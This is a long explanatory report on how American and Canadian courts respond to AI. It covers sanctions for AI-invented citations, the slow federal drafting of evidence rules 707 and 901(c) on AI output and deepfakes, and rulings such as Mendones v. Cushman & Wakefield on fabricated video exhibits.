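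The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, had a proposal for an AI certificate before it on 21 October 2026. Its agenda papers recommended against the certificate because Rule 11 already gave judges the tools they need, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The proposal has not produced an amendment. Law360's account of the meeting, *6th Circ.'s Sutton Floats Class Action Limits At Judiciary Panel*, focused mainly on class actions, litigation funding and access to immigration records. On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider work on AI rules. He cited worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

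If federal rulemakers changed their minds, a new rule would take years to come into force. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, contains no change to Civil Rule 11, and its amendments can take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, a certificate requirement proposed in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. The Tenth Circuit went from a draft to a rule in force in about three and a half months, because a court can change its local rules by itself.

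### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions on AI-invented material. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Riana Pfefferkorn used it to study 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool, and 18 of those named ChatGPT.

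Large firms have more people to check a brief and can pay for better databases. But small firms make up most of the American profession, so their 90% share of the cases overstates how much more careless they are. ChatGPT may likewise appear most often because more people use it. Pfefferkorn attributed much of the problem to overwork and too little support, and found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools make things up. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days.

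Paying for a specialist tool did not remove the risk. Products from Westlaw, one of the two big legal databases, came second on Pfefferkorn's list with six cases. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale first published in 2024, tested such tools on about 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 alone hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI research tool on 33% and two other commercial tools on 17% or more. The commercial tools search a database first and write from what they find, which makes wholly invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a real one. The products tested are now more than two years old, so the results help explain why lawyers got into trouble in 2024 but are a weaker guide to how far lawyers can trust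 a tool today.

Pfefferkorn left out people representing themselves, who appeared in another 160 American cases, more than lawyers did. They have no law licence or professional reputation to lose, and most would not have read an ABA opinion. A free chatbot may be the only help they can afford.

### How heavy the penalties are

The largest penalties have grown quickly since the $5,000 in *Mata*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles made two law firms pay $31,100, according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has imposed a $30,000 fine, and one matter in Oregon cost about $109,700. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months over briefs that unlicensed writers had drafted and whose citations the lawyers had not checked, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys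 For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*.

Also in June, a judge in Mississippi found invented cases in both sides' filings in a dispute over legal fees. Two lawyers had prepared the filings, and two others had signed them without reading them. Lat reported that the judge fined the four a total of $8,000 and disqualified them from the case. She also barred the two who had prepared the filings from her court's district for two years.

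Typical penalties are much lighter. When Charlotin's database stood at 912 cases, its fifty newest entries dated from 9 to 23 January 2026. Courts gave a warning in 21 of these and ordered someone to pay money in five, while nine list no outcome. Most of the warnings went to people without lawyers, whom judges tend to treat leniently. Penalties also vary for similar conduct. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 for not verifying AI work and not being frank about it. In November a Delaware judge sanctioned two of three lawyers $3,000 for invented authorities. The judge spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Some courts are not sure how far their powers go. An appeals panel in Washington noted an apparent gap in its sanctions rules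 when it acted against a bank's lawyer (Keckley, 2026, *DC Panel's Rare Rebuke Over AI Errors Flags Rules Gap*).

Whether bigger fines deter depends on what lawyers believe. Let q be the chance that an unchecked brief contains an invented case, c the chance that someone catches it and S the size of the sanction. The expected cost of not checking is

q × c × S

Suppose q is 5%, c is 50% and checking takes an hour worth $300. A $5,000 fine makes the expected cost of not checking $125, so a lawyer who cared only about money would not check. A $30,000 fine raises that cost to $750, and checking becomes cheaper. But a lawyer who thinks the tool never invents cases puts q at zero, so no fine would give them a reason to check. Pfefferkorn's findings suggest that many offenders believed this. If so, telling lawyers about the risk should prevent more invented citations than raising the fine.

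### What the growing count can show

Charlotin's total of 912 dates from about late January 2026, judging by its newest entry. By 22 September the total had passed 2,046 worldwide, including 1,397 in the United States, according to the National Law Review's article on the Fifth Circuit, which probably used the same database. At that rate, the worldwide total doubled about every seven months. The American total doubled roughly every five months, from about 274 in Pfefferkorn's download of October 2025. An unconfirmed worldwide total of 2,184 for 10 October would mean nearly eight new entries a day since 22 September. The counts are rough, since another National Law Review article had already put the American figure above 1,500 in June.

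All of these are totals of decisions, and they could rise even if filers were becoming more careful. The number of decisions that reach the database in a given period is

D = F × u × e × c × r

where F is the number of filings, u the share whose authors used AI, e the share of those with an invented authority that the filer missed, c the share of these that someone catches, and r the share of caught cases that end in a recorded decision. Deterrence works mainly by lowering e. If u, c and r each rose by half in a year, D would more than triple with no change in anyone's care. If e fell by a third at the same time, D would still more than double.

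Invented citations, their detection and their reporting have probably all increased. More lawyers and litigants use AI than in 2023, and opponents and clerks now know what to look for. Charlotin's collection first drew press coverage in May 2025, so he had to find the earlier decisions afterwards, and volunteers now send him new ones. He has also built software that checks references, which he offers to lawyers. In a Kansas case where the judge had not established whether a brief contained invented material, the software found at least two false citations, which suggests that courts miss some.

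The count may also include errors that AI didn't cause. Courts named a tool in only three of the fifty January entries and mostly inferred AI use from the errors. In October 2026, lawyers persuaded a US trade court judge that their "outlandish" mistakes came from sloppy editing (McLoone, 2026, *Trade Court Spares Attys Sanctions Over 'Outlandish' Errors*). The count also lags behind lawyers' behaviour, because judges rule months after a filing. The Delaware lawyers had filed their brief the year before.

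Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of deterrence. Only lawyers can lose a licence, so if that threat worked, their share of the cases should have fallen. People representing themselves made up 58% of the American cases in Pfefferkorn's download and 57% of the 44 American cases among the fifty from January. The share barely changed, which is mild evidence against deterrence. But the January sample is small, and lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public in those months, which would hide an improvement.

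### Did the warning fail?

One reading of this record is that the courts adapted well. The duty existed before the technology, and judges applied it within seven months without having to ban a useful tool. Even 1,397 decisions are very few compared with the tens of millions of cases that American courts take in each year. Most lawyers who use AI probably check their citations, though nobody has measured this. In the known cases, somebody usually found the false authority before a judge could rely on it, although AI errors have also appeared in judges' own orders.

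The people in the database had plenty of warning, though. *Mata* was widely publicized, and bar associations and judges repeated its lesson for three years. Lawyers who filed invented cases in 2026 had less excuse than Schwartz, and there were far more of them. Their opponents also spent hours searching for decisions that did not exist, often at the client's expense.

The two readings are compatible if one separates judges from filers. Judges learned quickly from a weak model, as expected under OpenAI's argument for early release, and their rule still fits the stronger models that followed. Filers are a much larger and changing group, and many go to court only once in their lives. Filers mostly learn one at a time, by getting caught. Courts took months to recognize the problem and make rules, but filers have lagged in complying since 2023, and there is no good evidence that the lag is ending.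 More certificates will probably shorten it only a little. Checking every citation when a paper is filed would stop an invented case whether or not the filer had heard of *Mata*, and a program can already do much of that checking.

The courts' present method also works only if someone has time to check a filing before the ruling. In November 2026 a lawyer in East St Louis, Illinois, answered nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions at a hearing by reading from an AI tool on his phone, and continued after she told him to argue the case himself. No opponent could check those answers as he gave them. On 30 November she barred lawyers and self-represented people from using AI during arguments and trials, writing that she had thought this "went without saying".

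## How US federal courts are drafting evidence rules for AI

Judges could punish invented citations straight away because Rule 11 already covered them. AI in evidence is harder because the judge must decide whether a jury may see a video or a computer's conclusion. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which date from 1975, do not clearly cover either case. The committee that drafts changes to them took up AI in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. By early December 2026 it had drafted two rules on AI and published one for comment, but neither was in force.

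### From a draft to a rule in force

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has nine voting members, including judges, trial lawyers, a federal public defender and a representative of the Justice Department. It meets twice a year. Its drafts go to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, usually called the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees for all the federal court rules. A draft must then get past several more bodies, each acting at its own time of year.

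| Stage | Who acts | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Advisory committee | One year or several |
| Permission to publish | Standing Committee | June |
| Public comment | Anyone who writes in or asks to testify | Mid-August to mid-February |
| Revision and second approval | Advisory committee, then Standing Committee | May and June |
| Approval | Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body | September |
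| Adoption | Supreme Court | October to the following April |
| Review | Congress, which can block the rule | Until 1 December |

The stages from publication onwards take about 28 months. Each stage has a fixed season, so a draft that misses one summer's publication usually waits a year for the next.

A proposed rule can also fail late in the process. In March 2026 the committees withdrew a rule on outside parties' briefs that had already reached the Supreme Court, because of privacy concerns and drafting errors, according to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026). Only one of 15 public commenters criticized a proposed change to Evidence Rule 609, which limits the use of old convictions against defendants who testify. But in the autumn the Judicial Conference's senior executive arm intervened and the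 Justice Department withdrew its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*.

### Unreliable output and inauthentic evidence

The committee decided early on that AI raises two problems for evidence. The first is acknowledged AI output, which a party offers as the product of an AI system, such as a program's opinion on whether two paintings are by the same artist. Everyone agrees that the opinion came from AI, but they dispute whether it is right. An error may be hidden in the program, which lawyers can't cross-examine.

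The second problem is deepfakes, which are images, recordings or documents that someone has made or altered with AI to pass as genuine. Here the dispute is over authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Authenticity is separate from accuracy, since an AI system's report can be authentic but wrong, and a fake recording can describe something that really happened.

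Reliability and authenticity fall under different standards of proof. A party offering expert testimony must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not reliable. For authenticity, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jury decides whether it is. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert testimony standard to AI output, and draft Rule 901(c) would raise the authenticity standard for suspected deepfakes.

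### Rule 707 as published in August 2025

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses. The party calling one must show that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI system has to meet this standard, so the judge examines the system too.

It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when no expert testifies. A police officer with no idea how a face recognition program works could run it and tell the jury that it found a match. Or a party could authenticate computer output with a written certificate under Rule 902(13) and call no witness. Suppose the face recognition program wrongly matches one face in 100,000 and the police search a million faces. On average, it will return ten innocent people, and an officer who only knew how to run the program could not tell the jury this.

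The committee drafted a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which had changed as recently as 2023 and applies to experts of every kind. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a defendant in a fraud trial who offers an accounting report, produced by an AI trained on millions of financial records, to show that the government's theory doesn't fit the data.

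According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee agreed on 10 June, and the comment period opened on 15 August.

### Premature, too broad or overdue

By 5 November, nearly three months into the comment period, nobody had commented. The committee had 59 written comments when the period closed in February 2026. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

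Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, since it also covers faxes and emails. They also found the exemption for simple instruments vague. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, praised the goal of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but said the rule's text would let in more of it (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The worry is that listing the conditions for AI evidence without an expert may suggest to judges that such evidence is acceptable.

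Some witnesses wanted standards written specifically for machine-generated evidence. A statement in the packet for the January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. Daniel Capra, the Fordham University law professor who drafts the committee's texts, replied that much AI evidence will be introduced through an expert witness anyway. A separate test would then subject the same evidence to two standards.

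The sharpest disagreement was over whether parties were already offering AI conclusions without an expert. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department said the committee was only anticipating this problem, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to manage trials. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, agreed and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of a phone. She thought a plain copy might need no expert, but that using an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the copy produces an opinion. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge can currently admit such an opinion through a lay witness without a Rule 702 check.

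Prosecutors and defenders have opposite interests here, because prosecutors offer most of this kind of evidence in criminal cases. Neither side gave the committee a count of cases, so its members had to choose between the two sides' accounts of what happens in courtrooms.

### The redraft of May 2026

Capra brought three versions to the committee's meeting on 7 May. The first required an expert to prove that the AI output was reliable, and the third also required an expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the second, which normally requires an expert but allows other proof.

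| Point | Published text, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as Google Maps distances |
| Expert to prove reliability | Not expressly required | Required except in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the commentary | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |

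According to the commentary to the redraft, evidence such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate might replace an expert. The commentary also lists questions for the judge, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the other side knows enough about how it works. For face recognition, the judge would have to ask about the vendor's advertised accuracy and the conditions of the search, such as database size and photograph quality.

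When nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its conclusions, the commentary tells judges to find, in most cases, that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing the system's training and producing validation studies that show few errors. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model might qualify this way even if no one could say why it flagged a particular scan.

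The definition of AI comes from a 2020 statute and covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This excludes faxes but arguably includes a 2005 satellite navigation device, which predicts an arrival time and recommends a route. Shapiro pointed out that the Justice Department uses a different definition and that many tools common in court combine AI with other technology.

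Rule 707 should last well as models improve because it tests only whether a method works. Its weak point is its definition of the tools it covers, which lawyers will argue over as AI spreads into ordinary software.

The changes were large enough to require another round of public comment. The committee put the redraft on the agenda of an autumn conference with outside experts instead of publishing it in August 2026. Civil Rule 45, which was in the same August 2025 package as Rule 707, stayed on schedule. According to WilmerHale's *Tim Cook And Gillian Farrell Outline What A Proposed Rule 45 Amendment* (2026), it reached the Supreme Court stage in October 2026 and would take effect on 1 December 2027 if adopted. Rule 707 could have taken effect on the same date. After the May meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away at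 the earliest, but suggested that the wait might show whether the problem was big enough to need a rule.

### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

The committee has never published its deepfake rule for comment. In drafting it, the committee started from two principles. A party should not be able to force an inquiry merely by calling an item a deepfake, and once that party has produced real evidence of fabrication, the other side should have to meet a higher standard than usual.

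Under the draft, the challenger must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item, wholly or partly, with generative AI. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A challenger must normally give notice before trial. The rule would also cover items that currently need no outside proof of authenticity, such as newspapers.

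The draft's important change is to give judges more of the decision about whether evidence is authentic. Under the current Rule 901, a video can go to the jury if a witness says he recognizes the people in it. But a good deepfake can fool someone who knows the person well, and the commentary says that such recognition will not ordinarily meet the draft's higher standard.

The draft rule does not cover evidence that is openly acknowledged to be AI output. Shapiro raised the example of prosecutions in which the government offers images that it says AI created. Capra answered that the rule would not apply, since nobody would be passing the images off as genuine.

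### One disputed video under both rules

Suppose a shop burns down and the owner sues a former employee. The owner's evidence includes a 20-second phone video that shows the employee lighting a rag in the stockroom. The owner's cousin, who worked with the employee for years, testifies that she recognizes his face and voice. The employee says he was at home and that the video is a deepfake.

Under the current rule, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could believe the cousin. A reasonable jury could, so the jurors see the video. The employee can tell them it is fake and call an expert if he can afford one, but they will already have seen what looks like him starting the fire.

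Under the draft, the result is the same if the employee only denies being the person in the video. But suppose he gives notice before trial and shows that the original file is missing, that the only copy first appeared on the owner's laptop two weeks after the fire, and that the laptop also had a voice-cloning program on it. That is probably enough for a reasonable person to find fabrication, so the owner needs stronger evidence than the cousin's testimony. He might produce the phone, a cloud backup dated the night of the fire or footage from a second camera. If the owner can't convince the judge, the jury never sees the video. If he does, the employee may still argue to the jury that it is fake, much as a defendant may tell jurors that police forced his confession after a judge has admitted it.

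The difference can be put in numbers. Let p be the judge's own estimate of the probability that the video is genuine, and m the highest estimate that a reasonable juror could hold. The present rule admits the video if

m > 1/2

and the draft, once the employee has made his showing, admits it only if

p > 1/2

The judge's own estimate, p, should be one that a reasonable juror could hold, so it is never higher than m. The draft can therefore exclude videos that the present rule admits, but not the reverse. If p is 40% and m is 65%, the present rule admits the video and the draft excludes it.

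That would keep genuine videos out too. If the judge's estimates are accurate, 40 of every 100 videos like this one are real, and the draft would exclude all 100. The committee justifies this on the grounds that almost anyone can now make a convincing fake at little cost, and that jurors are poorly placed to spot one. A judge sees many such disputes and can get better at deciding them.

Shapiro raised a more basic difficulty by asking how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes become undetectable. Capra conceded the point but said other signs could be enough, such as which device an item came from or which genuine items surround it. In the example, nothing in the picture reveals that the video is fake, and all the employee's evidence concerns where the file has been. Such evidence should remain useful as image generators improve, but it is much harder to get for a clip emailed from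 an anonymous account.

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, worried instead that a defendant might clear the first step fairly easily, for instance with a sworn statement that he is not the man in the video. Capra replied that the judge would have to find the statement sufficient. If judges generally accepted such statements, the first step would filter out very little, and prosecutors would need experts for many ordinary recordings.

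### Why the committee waited

When deepfakes first came up, the committee left the rules unchanged. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who had proposed a change, said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that members dismissed her proposal "out of hand" at an October meeting. She thought they were focusing on small problems and missing larger ones to come. In November 2024, the committee decided to write a rule but keep it in draft indefinitely. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quoted Shapiro as saying it was worth having something "in the bullpen", or in reserve.

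The main evidence for waiting is a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency. The Center surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Of these, 15 (1.6%) said they had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among those who had not, 82% said they would want some initial showing before looking into a claim of fabrication.

The survey counted challenges, which are a poor guide to the number of fakes. A deepfake good enough to fool the other side produces no challenge, so the count could stay low while the problem grew. False claims that genuine recordings are fake would raise the count. Federal courts also hear few family disputes, where judges have reported seeing fabricated recordings. One reply described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction after inventing audio or video evidence that got another person indicted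 before a judge learned it was fake. A narrow majority of the judges with no experience of such challenges still wanted the rules amended, so the survey supports waiting less clearly than the figure of 15 suggests.

Members who opposed publishing the draft in May 2026 had other reasons besides the survey. One said that judges had long dealt with forgeries that were hard to detect, and another said that submitting a deepfake is a crime, which deters people. Shapiro predicted that a special rule would encourage unfounded deepfake claims and delay trials. She also doubted that judges would enforce the notice requirement against criminal defendants. James Dever, the judge who chairs the Standing Committee, asked why the higher standard should apply only to fakes made with generative AI.

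Furman answered that AI fakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that a recording of someone doing wrong has an unusually strong effect on jurors. He was open to a rule covering every kind of forgery, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra resisted this because it would unsettle the law on other evidence, such as social media posts. The federal public defender wanted the draft published at once, and another member said it would be a mistake not to be vigilant.

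Furman had also pointed out that even a rule published that summer could not take effect before 1 December 2028. He nonetheless proposed a conference in the autumn, accepting that this would add another year, and nobody objected. Dever told the committee that the process was deliberative by design.

In June, Furman revealed that he had been the target of a deepfake himself. Overley (2026) reported in *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* that an AI video on social media showed him as a maniacal Nazi who had jailed a private equity executive "for being a Republican".

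### The October session in Boston

The conference took place on 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks mainly for corporate defendants, had sent questions in advance. The first question in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* was whether either rule was necessary.

Baker Botts reported that panellists discussing Rule 707 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The statutory definition was meant to solve this problem but had not. Technical staff from OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes were becoming so sophisticated that courts would find it increasingly hard to tell whether audio and video were authentic. Capra had told the committee in May that even the companies building the tools could not reliably detect the tools' output.

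That warning can support either side. If detection is failing, jurors need a judge to screen the evidence more than before. But the judge is no better equipped to detect fakes than the jury, and will often have the same thin evidence about where a file came from. Baker Botts described the committee as apparently split afterwards, possibly because so few judges had encountered the problem.

When officials moved closer to shelving the judiciary's AI rules in early November, Overley cited slow policymaking as one of the difficulties. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. If the advisory committee approved both drafts in the spring for publication that August, the rules could take effect in December 2029.

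### Is a rule held in reserve adaptation or delay?

A draft rule held in reserve has no effect in court, so the wait for a rule on AI evidence continues three years after the committee took up the subject. Having the draft ready could shorten the rest of that wait, but how much is an open question.

A reserve rule would save the time spent drafting, which for Rule 901(c) has taken six meetings, or about three years, but not the 28 months between publication and the rule taking effect. If a run of fabricated videos convinced everyone in September 2027 that the rule was needed, the committee could approve its draft that autumn, but publication would normally wait until August 2028, and the rule would take effect in December 2030. That is a delay of 39 months, longer than the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-5. A reserve rule would work much better if the judiciary also had a quick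 way to bring it into force.

The committee could have published Rule 901(c) in August 2026 and kept studying the draft during the 28-month process, without committing itself to the rule. It had said that publishing Rule 707 created no presumption that the rule would go forward, and the withdrawn rule on outside briefs shows that the judiciary can stop a rule even after it reaches the Supreme Court. One member objected that the public expects a published draft to be a real proposal and that the committee had other ways to collect information. That is a fair point about custom, but breaking with custom seems less serious than a year's delay.

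Issuing guidance is faster than amending the rules. When a proposal on jurors' questions to witnesses failed, the committee sent its text to the Federal Judicial Center, which put it in the benchbook that trial judges consult. The first step of Rule 901(c) could also go in the benchbook, since most of the judges surveyed would already ask for an initial showing, but the second step would need a rule change because a benchbook cannot raise the standard of proof that Rule 901 sets.

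Some lawyers think judges need training rather than new rules to handle AI evidence. The National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* points out that a Florida court used a legal test from 1923 when it first considered DNA evidence in 1988. It argues that existing rules can also handle deepfakes if judges understand what the technology can do. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because DNA evidence came with experts who could explain it and laboratories that could repeat the test, while a suspected deepfake may come with neither. Ontario's rules committee disagreed that training is enough, and by November 2026 it had sent proposed rules on AI evidence to the province's attorney general.

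If the public defenders are right that AI conclusions already reach juries without an expert, delaying Rule 707 does more harm than delaying Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes. The judicial survey asked about deepfakes, so it could not test the defenders' claim. Deepfakes have done little known harm in federal courts, though the worst cases are the ones nobody would notice.

OpenAI's argument for early release assumes that institutions learn what to prepare for by living with weaker models. After four years of that experience, federal rulemakers had only 15 reported challenges to consider, too few to persuade the sceptics. The members who wanted a deepfake rule in 2026 based their case mostly on where they expected the technology to go.

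## How judges handle deepfakes and AI-assisted evidence under existing law

While the federal committee held its deepfake rule in reserve, trial judges had to assess suspect recordings under existing law. Canadian courts, like American ones, set a low bar for admitting an item, and a witness's testimony is usually enough to meet it.

In *R. v. Jerome* (2026), an ordinary case in Canada's Territorial Court of Yukon, a man accused of aggravated assault offered a screenshot of text messages that contradicted his ex-wife's account of the evening. He testified that the screenshot came from his phone and identified who sent each message. The prosecution objected that he had not properly authenticated it, but Judge Cairns held that his testimony met the "modest threshold" for authentication. She gave the messages less weight because part of the exchange was missing and his lawyer had not shown them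 to the ex-wife when she testified.

### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

The best-documented ruling on deepfakes comes from a state court in Alameda County, California. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield in a housing dispute. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial, and submitted videos, photographs and screenshots of messages as evidence.

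Kolakowski became suspicious when she reviewed the exhibits. Three videos were supposed to show the same witness, Geri Haas. One looked real, and eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes Kolakowski's comparison of it with the other two. In the other two, the speaker had a different accent and rhythm, showed little expression, did not pause in the usual places, and made mouth movements that did not match the words. The footage also looped. In a photograph supposedly taken by a doorbell camera, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said that one screenshot came from Instagram and another from a Zoom chat, but both had the same menu bar.

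At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses were dead or that she could not reach them. In July Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain under oath why she should not end their case. According to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*, she also demanded the files' metadata, the information a device stores about when and how it made a file. The metadata included a copyright claim, which is unusual, and Kolakowski suspected somebody had added material later.

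Maridol Mendones then conceded that the videos involved AI but blamed Haas for supplying them. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus had filmed one of them with its rear camera. Kolakowski answered that Apple's AI software does not run on a phone that old, but people can make deepfakes without Apple's software. Still, the metadata and the explanation could hardly both be true, because a generated video does not come from a phone's rear camera. Michael Berman compared this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, an earlier case in which an expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in a harassing message she had offered as evidence.

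Kolakowski found that two videos were deepfakes and that some of the photographs and messages had been altered or generated. She remained suspicious of four other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. She decided against excluding the proven fakes because she or the defendant might miss others. She thought a fine was too light a penalty for fabricated testimony, and that referring the plaintiffs for prosecution was too severe and would do too little to repair the harm. On 9 September 2025 she dismissed the case permanently, and in early November she refused to reconsider, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

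The judge did all this without a special rule, which supports those who say that existing law is enough. But she needed a genuine recording of the same witness for comparison, plaintiffs whose explanations were not credible, and fakes crude enough to make her suspicious.

### Would those flaws show in a current fake?

The third condition is already out of date. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin called the Mendones video "incredibly primitive" by current standards. Heaton's organisation, CivAI, used popular consumer AI models to remake the fake witness and one of the fake message threads, and its versions were much more convincing. They are only an illustration, because CivAI exists to demonstrate what AI can do and did not test them on anyone.

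People in controlled experiments also struggle to tell real media from fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people were right 55.5% of the time on average. The 95% confidence interval, from 48.9% to 62.1%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. People did slightly better on audio than on video or still images. In 2025 Roca and colleagues at Microsoft reported the results of an online quiz in which about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements about whether single images were real or generated. They were right 62% of the time.

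A judge with such accuracy learns little from how a video looks. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a video is fake, then watches it and decides that it looks fake. If the judge is right 55% of the time on real and fake videos alike, the chance that it is fake rises only to about 12%. At 62% accuracy, it rises to about 15%. Kolakowski did much better because the fakes she saw were poor and she had information beyond the picture.

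Voice recordings are a particular problem because courts often accept them when a witness recognises the speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was an AI copy of that speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. When they heard one clip and had to say whether it was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time. The listeners did not know the speakers, so a friend or relative might do better, but an honest witness could still mistake a good clone for the real speaker.

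Deepfake detection software can be unreliable on material found online. Chandra and colleagues tested the leading open-source detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), their collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Compared with older laboratory tests, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall would reduce even a perfect detector to guessing. Commercial detectors and ones retrained on the new material did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

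All of these experiments used generators from 2025 or before, so they probably overstate how well people and older software would do now. They also tested isolated clips, while a court can ask where a clip came from. In a 2023 defamation case in Miami, a man who looked like the actor Nicolas Cage appeared by Zoom as a cyber specialist, and his words did not match his mouth. The judge ended the hearing when the man could not produce identification, the local television station WSVN reported. A better fake might have looked real, but the man would still have had to show identification.

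Fake evidence can harm someone before trial, when police and judges work quickly and often hear from one side, and before a court has the chance to question it. Heaton and colleagues describe a woman in Florida who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages that made it look as if she had broken a protective order. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges.

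### Genuine evidence called fake

If any recording might be fake, a guilty person can claim that a real one is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. It grows as fakes improve, and someone can use it even if no one has made a fake.

Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, found no reported civil ruling in Canada on an attempt to use a deepfake as evidence. Emily Hazlett, a litigator Mach interviewed, said that the criminal cases had typically involved defendants claiming that credible evidence was fake. She warned against taking comfort from the small number of cases, because any fake that fooled a court would not be among them.

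In *R. v. Flett*, the prosecution had Snapchat videos of the accused brandishing a handgun. The defence argued that the videos were deepfakes and that the court should exclude them unless the prosecution proved them real and unaltered. According to Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), the court accepted that the reliability of electronic evidence can be a genuine issue but held that the defence was merely raising the "spectre of AI". The court also relied on testimony that the people in the videos looked like the accused did when police arrested them.

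That testimony is weaker against a deepfake than against a claim of mistaken identity, because anyone faking a video of a person would make it look like them. It helps against a deepfake only if the match includes something a faker was unlikely to know, such as a fresh cut or the clothes worn that day. The stronger reason for the result is that the defence produced nothing to suggest fabrication.

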